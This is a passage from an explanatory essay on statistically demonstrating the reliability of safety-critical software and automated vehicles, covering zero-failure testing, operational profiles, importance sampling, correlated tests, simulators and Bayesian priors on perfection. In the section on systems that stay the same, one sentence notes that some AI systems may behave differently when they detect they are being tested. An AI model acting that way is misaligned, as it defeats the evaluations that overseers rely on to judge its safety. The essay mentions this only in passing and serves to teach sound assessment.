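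Butler and Finelli warn against reading too much into this. Testers can't choose how often a system has to act, and a flight control system has to act ten times a second or more. Systems that act less often usually do more work each time, so a tenth of a second may be too short for each test, and someone also has to check each answer. Butler and Finelli left slow systems out of their main conclusion because engineers don't usually class them as real-time systems.

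Protection systems, such as the one that shuts down a nuclear reactor in an emergency, are the best candidates for this kind of testing. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) reports that the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, needed a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁷, and that the design for a newer reactor required 10⁻⁹. By the rule of three, demonstrating 10⁻⁷ takes 30 million tests without a failure, or 35 days at a tenth of a second each. Demonstrating 10⁻⁹ takes 3 billion, or about a year on ten machines at the same speed.

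Fast, cheap computers have made it possible to run so many tests, but Littlewood and Strigini note that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test equipment and oracle are completely trustworthy. If an oracle misses half of all failures, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one. If it misses every failure of a certain kind, even 3 billion passed tests put no upper bound on the rate of such failures.

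In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini explained that their 1993 paper was meant to show how much evidence each claim requires, so that readers could judge whether they could obtain it. Readers had often taken from it a fixed limit for all software, and cited a pfd of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ as the best that anyone could demonstrate. The paper does mention 10⁻⁴, as the best value that British nuclear guidelines allowed anyone to assume for safety-critical software. Littlewood and Strigini replied that they had claimed no general limit. They call it absurd to apply the same limit to a protection system, which may consist of a few lines of code without an operating system, and to air traffic control, which depends on huge networks of interacting programs.

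### 275 million miles without a death

A low death rate is hard to demonstrate for cars because they drive continuously and deaths are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research institute RAND, applied the zero-failure calculation to them. Human drivers in the United States had a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If each mile counts as a test, demonstrating a lower rate at 95 per cent confidence would take about 275 million miles without a death (ln 0.05 / ln(1 − 1.09 × 10⁻⁸)).

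In the mailing-list post *Autonomously Driven Car Kills Pedestrian*, Smith (2018) quotes the report's estimate that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this. A test that allowed for one death would need 435 million miles.

The blog Driverless Future objects that the calculation should count fatal crashes instead of deaths, which gives 291 million miles. That is reasonable, since deaths in the same crash are not independent events, but it changes the result by only 6 per cent. The blog also calculates that 67 million miles would be enough at 50 per cent confidence, but at that level a car no safer than a human driver would pass half the time.

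The same report also gives a much larger figure, 8.8 billion miles, for the different task of estimating the death rate to within 20 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. The estimate needs about 96 deaths, the number expected over that distance at the rate for human drivers. The same fleet of 100 cars would take 400 years to drive that far. A mailing-list post called *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* questions the fleet size, since 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. The larger fleet would save time, but it would consist of ordinary people's cars, sold before anyone had shown that they were safe.

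Showing a small improvement also takes billions of miles. According to *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), RAND's figure for showing that a fleet is 20 per cent safer than human drivers is 5 billion miles. The zero-failure formula gives only 344 million miles, but a fleet that was 20 per cent safer would have three deaths on average over that distance and a 5 per cent chance of none. Testers would therefore have to count many deaths to distinguish the fleet's death rate from that of human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* criticises such estimates for relying on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposes a method for zero to ten fatal crashes.

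More frequent kinds of harm are much easier to test for. Americans suffered 77 injuries per 100 million miles driven in 2013, so about 3.9 million miles without an injury would show a lower rate. That would be little evidence of a lower death rate, unless somebody can show that injury and death rates fall together.

All these figures depend on the assumptions that every mile is equally dangerous and that the software doesn't change. Zhao and colleagues make the same simplifying assumptions for comparison, but they note that developers keep updating the software during road tests. If a developer released an update every month, then on a strict reading the count of miles would restart at zero each time.

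### Can deterministic software have a failure probability?

Some engineers reject all such calculations for software. Metal parts corrode or crack, and the time this takes varies from part to part. A program doesn't wear out, and if it fails in certain circumstances, it fails whenever exactly those circumstances recur. Daniels and Tudor (2022) argue in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* that the usual models assume a program has the same chance of success on every run, and that most programs violate this assumption.

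One of their examples is a program with a counter that goes back to zero after 65,535 and then causes a wrong output. The program runs correctly 65,535 times, which by the rule of three supports a pfd below about 1 in 21,900, but it is certain to fail on the next run. Another example is a program that can't handle 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020.

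The standards also differ. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, recommends statistical testing. For its strictest level, it lists 300,000 demands without a failure at 95 per cent confidence. The aviation guidance DO-178C gives no method for predicting software reliability, on the grounds that the available methods did not produce results that warranted confidence.

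The reply to the objection of principle is that the inputs are random. Butler and Finelli agree that software is either correct or incorrect, but it receives an unpredictable sequence of inputs from its environment and fails when one of them triggers a fault. Ladkin and Littlewood define the probability of failure on demand (pfd) as the probability that the program gives a wrong answer to an input drawn at random from those it will receive. This equals the total probability of the inputs on which the program fails.

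The shuttle that always pulls out in front of fast motorcycles is deterministic, yet its pfd is 1 in 2,000 on the road popular with motorcyclists and 1 in 200,000 on the quiet road. A series of 2,995 random merges would have a 78 per cent chance of revealing the fault on the popular road and a 1.5 per cent chance on the quiet one. The pfd therefore belongs to the software together with its operational profile, and a figure measured on one road can't be quoted for the software in general.

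Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answers the examples one by one. The calculation needs *Bernoulli trials*, which have two possible outcomes, the same chance of failure each time and no influence on one another. Ladkin objects that Daniels and Tudor never define a trial, and that a run that inherits its counter from the previous run isn't a Bernoulli trial. This problem doesn't arise if the program starts from the same known state each time. The leap-day program uses the date as an input, and nobody should expect tests on past dates to support a claim about future ones.

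Resetting is a remedy only if the system is also reset in service. The faulty door interlock with the hidden third state works at the first stop after a reset and can fail at the second. If testers reset it before every stop, it passes all 2,995 tests, but the shuttle still drives off with its doors open on its first day in service. For such systems, Ladkin and Littlewood describe treating everything the system receives between resets as a single input. If the town switches the interlock off every night, one trial is a whole day of stops. Supporting a claim of fewer than one failing day in 1,000 then requires 2,995 simulated days, and this fault would show up on the first.

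The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Daniels and Tudor accept that the assumption may hold for a simple interlock that stores nothing. Ladkin accepts that developers can't just take a number from the IEC table and apply it to their software. Ladkin and Littlewood require evidence that testers detected every failure and that the chance of failure stayed constant. They know of very few cases in which anyone had adequately demonstrated the reliability of safety software to assessors. Failure probabilities can make sense for software, but the objection that people misuse them is well supported.

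Critics of the statistics still need some other reason to trust a program. Daniels and Tudor recommend mathematical proof and better requirements. They also defend the aviation guidance by noting that in nearly 30 years of service, no passenger jet was lost because software developed under it had failed to meet its requirements. That is also an inference from a sample without failures, and it needs the same kind of assumptions. Littlewood and Strigini argued in 2011 that even a dispute about the best development practices is about which of them make accidents less frequent, and is therefore a question about probabilities.

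Ladkin describes a colleague whose company makes sensors for chemical plants. Software has caused no failures in the sensors for decades, but the company wrote it before IEC 61508 existed. To use the sensors in a new safety-critical plant, the company would nominally have to rewrite the software according to the standard, replacing programs that have a long record with new ones that have none. A statistical argument could make the rewrite unnecessary, provided that the new plant makes the same demands on the sensors as the old ones did.

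## When do test results carry over to operation?

The sensor company's record supports a claim about a new plant only if the new plant makes the same demands on the sensors, and the town's shuttle raises the same problem. Suppose the shuttle has passed 299,572 test merges without a collision, enough to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 at 95 per cent confidence. This bound holds in operation only if:

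- the test merges are a random sample of the merges that the shuttle will make in service;
- the outcome of one test doesn't influence, or share a cause with, the outcome of another;
- the test oracle notices every collision;
- the shuttle in service is the same as the one the town tested;
- for merges in a simulator, the simulated shuttle fails wherever the real one would.

### Tests that match the operational profile

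Littlewood (2005), in *Dependability Assessment of Software-based Systems*, calls statistical methods based on operational testing the only direct way to evaluate reliability. These methods require test data that is statistically representative of use. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, explain that for a program that responds to changing readings, one test has to be a whole sequence of readings. A test of the shuttle merging therefore includes the seconds in which a car approaches, disappears behind a parked lorry and reappears.

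Tests that don't match operation can still support a safety claim if the tester knows how large the mismatch is. Suppose no situation is more than *k* times as common in operation as in the tests. Then each situation in which the system fails is also at most *k* times as common, so the probability of failure on demand (pfd) is at most *k* times as high. If the town tested in summer, and merges into low sun are four times as common in December, the bound of 1 in 100,000 weakens to 1 in 25,000. If operation includes a situation that never occurred in the tests, there is no such *k* and the tests support no bound.

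The town can check this condition by comparing the test merges with traffic counts on the route, and repeating the comparison once the shuttle is in service. The comparison covers only what the logs record, so if nobody notes whether approaching cars have their lights on, the town will miss any change in how often drivers use them.

### Scenarios or miles?

In mile-based testing, developers of automated vehicles let a vehicle drive and face whatever situations arise. In scenario-based testing, they list types of situation, such as "a motorcycle approaches from the right at 30 to 120 km/h", and choose test configurations from each. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that software engineers have compared these two approaches for decades under other names. Mile-based testing is a form of random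 testing, which draws inputs from the operational profile, and scenario-based testing is a form of partition testing, which divides the inputs into classes and tests some from each.

The industry prefers scenario tests because random driving takes millions or billions of miles. But a developer who has tested every scenario type on the list still has no figure for the residual risk. Suppose the list has forty types and the shuttle passes 25 tests of each. For any one type, 25 clean tests rule out only failure rates above about 11 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. If that type makes up nearly all the merges on the route, the overall failure rate could be close to 11 per cent. Passing a thousand tests drawn at random from the operational profile would have supported a bound of 0.3 per cent at the same confidence.

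To get an overall rate from scenario tests, the developer needs to know how often each type occurs. Zhao and colleagues define the *probability of failure per scenario* (pfs) as the chance that the vehicle fails in a scenario drawn at random from operation. It equals the failure rate within each type, multiplied by that type's share of operation and added up over all types. Suppose every merge on the shuttle's route belongs to one of three types:

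| What approaches | Share of merges | Failure rate within the type | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 98% | 2 in 1,000,000 | 1.96 in a million |
| Bicycle | 1.99% | 1 in 10,000 | 1.99 in a million |
| Speeding motorcycle | 0.01% | 1 in 50 | 2.00 in a million |
| All merges | 100% | | 5.95 in a million |

The overall failure rate is about 1 in 168,000, which meets the town's limit of 1 in 100,000. The three types contribute almost equally, although the shuttle is 10,000 times as likely to fail in front of a speeding motorcycle as in front of a car. If speeding motorcycles made up 0.1 per cent of merges instead of 0.01, the overall rate would be about 1 in 42,000, which exceeds the limit. The tests within each type also have to follow the operational profile. If testers chose only the fastest motorcycles, the rate of 1 in 50 would overestimate the failure rate for speeding motorcycles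 as a whole.

Many developers run scenario tests mainly to find and repair faults. Zhao and colleagues adapt an older model from software testing to determine which kind of testing leaves the vehicle safer. In the simplest version, the vehicle has one fault, any failed test reveals it, and the repair removes it completely without adding another. If a random test fails with probability *q*, the fault survives *t* random tests with probability (1 − *q*)^*t*, so the expected pfs afterwards is *q*(1 − *q*)^*t*. For scenario tests, the calculation uses the chance of failure in each scenario type instead of *q*.

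Suppose a fault makes the shuttle fail in 1 in 2,000 merges, and the town can run only 1,000 tests. The town can choose them all at random or run 25 of each of the forty types. The table gives the chance of finding the fault in two cases.

| Where the fault lies | 1,000 random merges | 25 tests of each type |
|---|---|---|
| In a quarter of merges with a motorcycle, a type that makes up 1 in 500 merges | 39% | 99.9% |
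| In 1 in 1,000 merges with a single car, a type that makes up half of all merges | 39% | 2.5% |

When each type gets the same number of tests, scenarios do better than random merges if the type with the fault makes up less than one fortieth of operation, and worse if it makes up more. If a fault is spread evenly over all types, scenarios do better only if the testers choose configurations that trigger it more often than ordinary traffic does. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither method is always better. A developer who doesn't know where the remaining faults lie can't know in advance which method will find more of them, which seems a good reason to use both.

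Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a vehicle much safer either. In 1984 Edward Adams published an analysis of faults that customers had reported in IBM's software. Many were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure on average once in 5,000 years of running. Accounts of his figures differ. Littlewood and Zhao and colleagues put the share of such bugs at more than 60 per cent, whereas Ladkin (2005), in *Taking Software Seriously*, says that one third of the customers' reports concerned them. The lower figure agrees with the one Littlewood and Strigini gave in 1993.

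Fixing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents as many failures as fixing a thousand faults that each cause one every 5,000 years. Random testing tends to find the faults that fail most often first, while a search for unusual scenarios may find mostly faults that rarely cause failures. Those faults can still matter in a large fleet. If 50,000 vehicles each run continuously with the same fault, and it causes one failure per vehicle every 5,000 years, the fleet will have about ten failures a year.

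### Situations that nobody has seen yet

The weighted sum leaves out any scenario type that isn't on the list. Testers can estimate how often such types will turn up, using a method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Suppose the shuttle's log contains 50,000 encounters with other road users, sorted into types, and 20 of the types occur exactly once.

1. Take one encounter out of the log and check whether its type occurs among the other 49,999.
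2. Put it back and do the same with every other encounter in turn.
3. The type is missing from the rest of the log only for the 20 encounters whose type occurred once.
4. So 20 in 50,000 encounters, or 0.04 per cent, would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. This is the estimate for the next encounter.

At 1,000 encounters a day, the shuttle should meet a new type about every two and a half days. The estimate is rough because 20 is a small number, and another log of the same length might have had 12 or 28 such types. It also assumes that future encounters come from the same operational profile as those in the log.

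A new type of encounter isn't necessarily dangerous. But suppose the town wants to show fewer than one collision in 100,000 encounters. If new types make up 0.04 per cent of encounters, the shuttle must collide in fewer than 1 in 40 of those, even if it never collides in familiar ones (0.04 per cent divided by 40 is 1 in 100,000). Tests of the known types alone can't show this. The town could instead keep a group of types out of development and then test the shuttle on them.

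The estimate also depends on how finely the town sorts encounters into types. If "cyclist" is a single type, a cyclist carrying a ladder does not count as a new type. If the list distinguishes cyclists by what they carry, more types will occur only once, and the estimate rises. The types should therefore separate situations that the shuttle might handle differently, and the town should settle them before counting.

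### Importance sampling

If the dangerous situations are known but rare, testers can produce them more often than they occur on the road and correct for this afterwards, a method called *importance sampling*. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) defines the ordinary crash rate as the probability of a crash when scenarios follow their natural distribution *p*. The plain estimate of this rate is the number of crashes divided by the number of tests.

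In importance sampling, testers draw scenarios from another distribution, *q*, that contains more dangerous ones. Each crash in a scenario *x* then counts not as 1 but as *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*). The estimate is

(1/*n*) × the sum of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over all tests that end in a crash,

where *n* is the number of tests. On average this gives the true crash rate, provided that *q* never gives zero probability to a scenario that can occur on the road and cause a crash.

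On the quiet road, the shuttle meets a fast motorcycle at the wrong moment in 1 merge in 200,000, and always pulls out in front of it, causing a crash. Suppose the testers include such a motorcycle in half of 1,000 simulated merges. They then weight each crash by the motorcycle's frequency on the road divided by its frequency in the tests, which is (1/200,000)/(1/2), or 1/100,000. About 500 crashes, multiplied by this weight and divided by 1,000 tests, give the correct crash rate of 1 in 200,000, with a typical error of about 3 per cent. Random merges would have to produce about 1,000 crashes to give the same precision, which would take about 200 million merges.

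Researchers have applied the method to manoeuvres such as lane changes and car-following. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the simulated traffic around a vehicle to create dangerous situations, and reported that this made the evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* continues this work.

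*Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) identifies choosing the distribution *q* as the critical step. A good choice requires knowing roughly where the failures lie. Suppose the shuttle also hits cyclists in one combination of light and speed, which occurs in 1 merge in 10,000. The true crash rate is then about 1 in 9,500. The 500 simulated merges without a fast motorcycle have only a 5 per cent chance of including this combination. If they miss it, the testers will still report about 1 in 200,000, with an apparent error of 3 per cent, though the true rate is about 20 times higher.

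The remedy is to draw enough tests from ordinary traffic as well, but 500 ordinary merges without a crash support an upper bound of only 0.6 per cent on the rate of failures that nobody thought of. Lowering that bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 ordinary merges, the same number as without importance sampling. Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the testing needed to measure a known danger, but not the testing needed to rule out unknown ones.

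### Tests that pass or fail together

Suppose the shuttle fails at every merge in one kind of heavy rain, which falls on one day in 1,000, and never fails otherwise. The town picks a day at random and runs 2,995 test merges, all in the same weather. Each merge has the same chance of heavy rain as in operation, so the tests match the operational profile. The shuttle has a pfd of 1 in 1,000, but it has a 99.9 per cent chance of passing every test. If the merges had been independent, that chance would have been 5 per cent.

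Less extreme cases lie in between. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers: the pfd, *x*, and the probability *λ* that a failure is followed by another failure. The chance of passing *n* tests in a row is then

(1 − *x*) × (1 − (1 − *λ*)*x*/(1 − *x*))^(*n*−1).

If *λ* equals *x*, the tests are independent and this is the familiar (1 − *x*)^*n*. For a system with a pfd of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives:

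| Probability that another failure follows a failure | Chance of passing 2,995 tests |
|---|---|
| 0.001 (independent tests) | 5% |
| 0.5 | 22% |
| 0.9 | 74% |
| 1 | 99.9% |

When *λ* is 0.9, failures come in runs of ten on average, and the tester needs about ten times as many tests for the same confidence. When *λ* is 1, more tests don't help. As Salako and Zhao point out, a system with a pfd just above 1 in 10,000 then has a probability of almost 0.9999 of passing any number of tests.

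They also show that a long run of passed tests can eventually reduce a sceptical assessor's confidence. A simplified version of their calculation shows why. Suppose that before testing, an assessor gives three possibilities these probabilities:

- 75 per cent: the pfd is 1 in 100,000 and the tests are independent;
- 20 per cent: the pfd is 1 in 1,000 and the tests are independent;
- 5 per cent: the pfd is 1 in 1,000 and all the tests pass or fail together.

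After 10,000 passed tests, the second possibility is practically ruled out, and the assessor's confidence in the good system has risen from 75 to 93 per cent. But even the good system is unlikely to pass 300,000 independent tests, since it would be expected to fail about three of them, whereas a system whose tests all pass together would pass any number. After 300,000 passed tests, confidence in the good system has therefore fallen to 43 per cent, and after a million it is below 0.1 per cent. By then the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with the tests. They may be too easy, or the oracle may be failing to detect failures.

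The fall depends on the assumption that even the good system fails occasionally. Salako and Zhao's follow-up paper considers a reactor protection system simple enough that it might contain no faults. If an assessor starts with a 70 per cent belief that the system is free of faults and a 5 per cent belief that the tests pass or fail together, confidence levels off at about 93 per cent instead of collapsing. The paper also finds that in some cases a few isolated failures leave an assessor more confident than no failures would, because isolated failures are evidence that the tests can fail and don't all fail together.

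Failures cluster partly because the inputs to a control system usually change gradually, so a system that has reached a situation it can't handle may stay in it for a while. A first failure can also corrupt the program's memory and make the next failure more likely. A thousand independent passes look the same in the results as a thousand copies of one pass, so testers have to look at how they produced the tests. The town could spread its merges over many days, drivers and weather conditions. Where it can't rule out a common cause, it could count a whole day as one trial, as with the door interlock.

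### An oracle that notices every failure

For driving, it is often unclear what an oracle should count as a failure. Simon Burton of Bosch points out in the University of York's *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020) that nobody has a detailed specification of what an automated vehicle should do under all possible conditions, which makes it hard to define when a vehicle has passed a test.

Testers can check an oracle by giving it recordings of known failures. If it detects all of 299 randomly chosen failures, its detection rate is above 99 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, and the bound on the pfd needs to rise by only about 1 per cent. This holds for failures like those in the recordings, but the oracle may still miss other kinds, such as a shuttle forcing a cyclist off the road.

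Some failures are hard to judge even with a complete recording. Suppose a safety monitor stops the shuttle from pulling out whenever the monitor detects danger. If it intervenes and no accident follows, the danger may have been real or the alarm may have been false. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes how researchers simulate what would have happened without the intervention, but notes that the answer depends on the simulation.

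Salako and Muhammad mainly study logs that record that a monitor failed, but not whether it raised a false alarm or missed a danger. They show that treating all failures alike can make an assessor far too confident, even though it might seem cautious.

They use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only the prior beliefs that evidence supports, and the method gives the lowest confidence compatible with them. In their example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure before testing that the monitor makes at most about one wrong decision in 9 billion, and assumes that neither type of failure can be rarer than 1 in 10¹⁵. The monitor makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95 per cent confidence in a certain bound, and then fails once. They then ask how many more correct decisions would restore that confidence.

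It takes about 10¹³ if the assessor knows the type of the failure, but the calculation gives a number about a thousand times smaller if the log doesn't record the type. The numbers differ because a good monitor might almost never make one type of error, so a failure of that type would be strong evidence that the monitor isn't good. Without the type, the calculation doesn't include this possibility separately, so the failure seems less alarming than it may be.

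These numbers are illustrative, and the lowest possible confidence is a demanding standard. In the example, missing types made no difference as long as there were no failures. A simple remedy for missing types is to calculate the confidence for every possible combination of types and use the lowest, which Salako and Muhammad prove is safe. Recording the types from the start is better, since an assessor may not be able to reconstruct them years later.

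### A system that stays the same

On a strict reading, every software update resets the count of clean tests to zero, and Burton notes that a change to the vehicle's environment does the same. A new camera, a retrained neural network or a revised map can also change how a vehicle behaves. Some AI systems may behave differently because they detect that someone is testing them.

The developer may not have to start testing again if they can show that the new version rarely behaves differently from the old one. If both versions receive the same inputs, then whenever the new one fails, either the old one would have failed too or the two would have made different decisions. So the new pfd is at most the old pfd plus the probability that the two versions decide differently.

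The town can estimate this probability by replaying recorded merges through both versions. If the versions make the same decision in all of 299,572 randomly chosen merges, the town can be 95 per cent confident that they differ in fewer than 1 in 100,000 merges. Together with the earlier tests, this supports a pfd below 2 in 100,000 for the new version. The combined confidence is at least 90 per cent, because each of the two bounds has a 5 per cent chance of being wrong. The comparison needs an oracle only where the versions differ, so engineers have to judge only those merges.

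Replaying recordings works for testing a single decision, such as whether to pull out. It works less well for a whole drive, because if the new version brakes earlier than the old one did, other cars would have reacted differently, and the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened. The recordings must also be new to the developer, because recordings used to adjust the new version are no longer a random sample of the situations it will meet.

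### A simulator that fails where the real shuttle fails

Simulators make it practical to run many tests, but a simulated shuttle may brake better than the real one or detect cyclists that the real camera misses. Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of how well a simulator estimates risk. The tester estimates the failure rate from real tests and from simulated ones. The simulator is good enough if, with a stated confidence, the two estimates differ by less than a stated tolerance. Their example uses near misses, a tolerance of 2 percentage points and a required confidence of 95 per cent.

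| Stage | Near misses in simulation | Rate | Confidence that the estimates differ by less than 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| More simulated tests | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.9% | just over 95% |

Each row is compared with the 17 near misses in 500 real scenarios, or 3.4 per cent. More simulated tests reduce the error due to chance, but only a better simulator reduces the systematic difference. In the example, the tester then runs 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and finds 1,415 near misses, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from 2.69 to 2.98 per cent. This narrow interval applies only to the simulator's rate. The rate on the road could still differ from the simulator's by a percentage point or two, and the 3.4 per cent measured there lies outside the interval.

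Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has limits. Two equal rates can come from different failures, for instance if the simulated shuttle has near misses with cyclists and the real one with lorries. It is also a poor check on rare events. If the real shuttle collides once in 100,000 merges, 500 real merges will almost certainly include no collision, and a simulator that can't produce collisions would match that result perfectly. So a mismatch is good evidence that something is wrong, but a match is weaker evidence that the simulator is right. Zhao and colleagues also suggest treating the two kinds of error differently, since a simulated failure that never happens on the road wastes some effort, but a real danger missing from the simulator can kill someone.

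A stricter check would run the same configurations on the road and in the simulator and look for merges in which the real shuttle fails but the simulated one passes. The pfd on the road is at most the pfd in the simulator plus the probability of such a merge. But to show by random sampling that this probability is below 1 in 100,000, the town would need about 300,000 real merges, each with a simulated copy, and that many real merges would have supported the bound without a simulator.

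Statistical comparison alone therefore can't make simulated merges a cheap substitute for real ones when the required failure rate is very low. The town would need other evidence that the simulator is accurate, such as measured stopping distances that match its braking model on every surface in the operational design domain, and recordings that show how often the real sensors miss a cyclist. Zhao and colleagues likewise want to combine test results with evidence about the simulator's physical models and the quality of its development, but leave the method to future work.

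## How can test results be combined with proofs and other evidence?

If the town can't run enough merges to demonstrate the failure rate it needs, it might hope to make up for the missing tests with other evidence, such as a proof about part of the software, a code review or records of a careful development process. An assessor then has to decide what that evidence shows.

### What careful engineering makes more likely

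Regulators ask for a more thorough process for more critical software. *The Challenge of High-Assurance Software* (Rushby, 2013) counts 28 objectives in the aviation guidance DO-178B for the software level where failure would have minor effects, and 66 for the level where failure could be catastrophic. The corresponding limits on the failure rate are 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁹ per hour. Nobody has shown that the 38 extra objectives make software a million times more reliable, and *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) quotes a passage from the guidance that rules out deriving a failure rate from these levels.

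Reviews and proofs aim to leave no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, point out that knowing how many faults remain would not give a failure rate, since some faults cause failures far more often than others. But a system without faults has a failure rate of zero. They therefore treat evidence from reviews and proofs as support for a *probability of perfection*, the degree of belief that a system contains no fault that could cause the failure in question. On this view, more objectives give an assessor more reason to believe that a given program is correct, without making it more correct.

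"Perfect" here means free of dangerous failures, which is not the same as meeting the written requirements. Rushby's example of software that was correct but imperfect comes from an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped, and the crew found some of the tanks critically low on fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one in better condition was supposed to control the output. Both had faults, and the one that took control could not send anything. The backups stayed off because the two computers had not both reported a complete failure.

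A perfect system never fails, however long it runs and however often each kind of demand occurs. A system that will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime has a 90 per cent chance of never failing if its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is about 1 in 100,000. A 90 per cent probability that the system is perfect gives at least the same chance, even over a million demands.

Such a belief is plausible only for small programs. In the conference talk *Limits to Dependability Assurance*, Littlewood (2007) describes a rate of one fault per thousand lines as first class, even in safety-critical industries. If faults occur independently at that rate, the chance that a program has none falls quickly as its length increases. The table shows this chance for the 32-line monitor and the 2,162-line controller described earlier, and for a 100,000-line program.

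| Length of program | Expected faults | Chance of no faults | Chance if a proof removes nine faults in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 lines | 0.032 | 97% | 99.7% |
| 2,162 lines | 2.2 | 12% | 81% |
| 100,000 lines | 100 | practically zero | about 1 in 22,000 |

These figures are rough. Many faults aren't dangerous, and an average over many programs may not fit a particular one. Strigini and Povyakalo add that nobody can be sure how many faults past programs contained, because some faults may never have shown up.

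### How a belief in perfection strengthens passed tests

An expert might be 99 per cent confident that a component's probability of failure on demand is below 1 in 100,000, and conclude that it is safe to treat a bound of 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) examined this kind of reasoning in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. The expert's confidence leaves a 1 per cent chance that the probability is higher, and in the worst case the component would then fail on every demand. The chance of failure on a random demand could be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00001, or about 1 in 100, which is ten times the bound the expert wanted to treat as certain.

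Passed tests help because a component that always fails would not have passed them. Suppose an assessor believes with probability *q* that the door interlock is perfect, and that if it isn't, it has some unknown probability of failure on demand (pfd), *p*. The interlock then passes *n* independent tests drawn from the operational profile. The assessor wants to know the chance that it will also pass the next *n*.

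1. A perfect interlock passes every test. An imperfect one passes *n* tests with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. Call this probability *x*.
2. Before testing, the chance of passing the first *n* tests was *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*. The chance of passing all 2*n* was *q* + (1 − *q*)*x*².
3. Once the interlock has passed *n* tests, the chance that it passes the next *n* is therefore (*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*²) / (*q* + (1 − *q*)*x*).
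4. The assessor doesn't know *x*, and so uses the value that makes this chance smallest. Setting the derivative to zero gives (1 − *q*)*x*² + 2*qx* − *q* = 0, so *x* = √*q*/(1 + √*q*).
5. With this value, the chance is 2√*q*/(1 + √*q*).

| Prior probability of perfection | Chance that the next *n* tests also pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | at least 48% |
| 50% | at least 83% |
| 90% | at least 97.4% |
| 99% | at least 99.7% |

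Strigini and Povyakalo published the formula in step 3 for any number of past and future demands, and proved that a least favourable pfd exists. The expression in step 5 follows when the numbers of past and future demands are equal. Their method is conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad applied to safety monitors and Bishop and colleagues also used.

The least favourable pfd is neither very high nor very low. Suppose *q* is 90 per cent and the interlock has passed 1,000 tests:

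| Pfd of the interlock if it is imperfect | Chance that the next 1,000 tests also pass |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.1% |
| 1 in 1,390 | 97.4% |
| 1 in 500 | 98.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 99.9% |

An interlock that fails once in 200 demands would almost certainly have failed during the tests, and one that fails once in 100,000 will probably not fail in the next 1,000 demands either. If the assessor thinks several values of *p* are possible, the result can only be higher, because *x* and *x*² both become averages, and the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average.

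Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer with no prior knowledge would give a system that has not yet failed only an even chance of running without failure for as long again. By the formula above, believing there is a one-in-nine chance that the system is perfect is enough to guarantee at least those odds. The guarantee weakens over longer periods. With *q* at 90 per cent and 1,000 passed tests, the chance of surviving the next 100 demands is at least 99.6 per cent. For the next 10,000 demands it is at least 92.7 per cent, and it never falls below 90 per cent, however many demands follow.

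A single failure reduces the probability of perfection to zero. Because the assessor has made no claim about the pfd of an imperfect system, they must then assume that the pfd is high. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, since engineers normally react to such a failure by withdrawing the product and looking for the fault.

They also warn that an assumption that looks pessimistic can give optimistic results. An assessor might assume that the pfd of an imperfect interlock is equally likely to have any value from 0 to 1, so that it fails half the time on average. But interlocks that bad hardly ever pass 1,000 tests, so once this one passes, the assessor is almost sure that it is perfect. The calculated chance of failure in the next 1,000 demands is then 0.006 per cent, compared with 2.6 per cent in the worst case.

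### 69 million miles instead of 275 million

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) apply conservative Bayesian inference to automated vehicles in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They ask how much of Kalra and Paddock's requirement of 275 million miles without a death still applies if an assessor already has good reason to think the vehicle is safe.

No vehicle is perfect in this sense, because a tyre can burst at high speed whatever the software does. They therefore assume that the rate of fatal events can't be below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. In their main example, the assessor is 90 per cent sure before the road tests that the rate is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ per mile, a hundredth of the human rate.

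1. A belief of 90 per cent means odds of 9 to 1 that the vehicle meets this goal. Confidence of 95 per cent requires odds of 19 to 1, so the miles driven must multiply the odds by 19/9, or 2.11.
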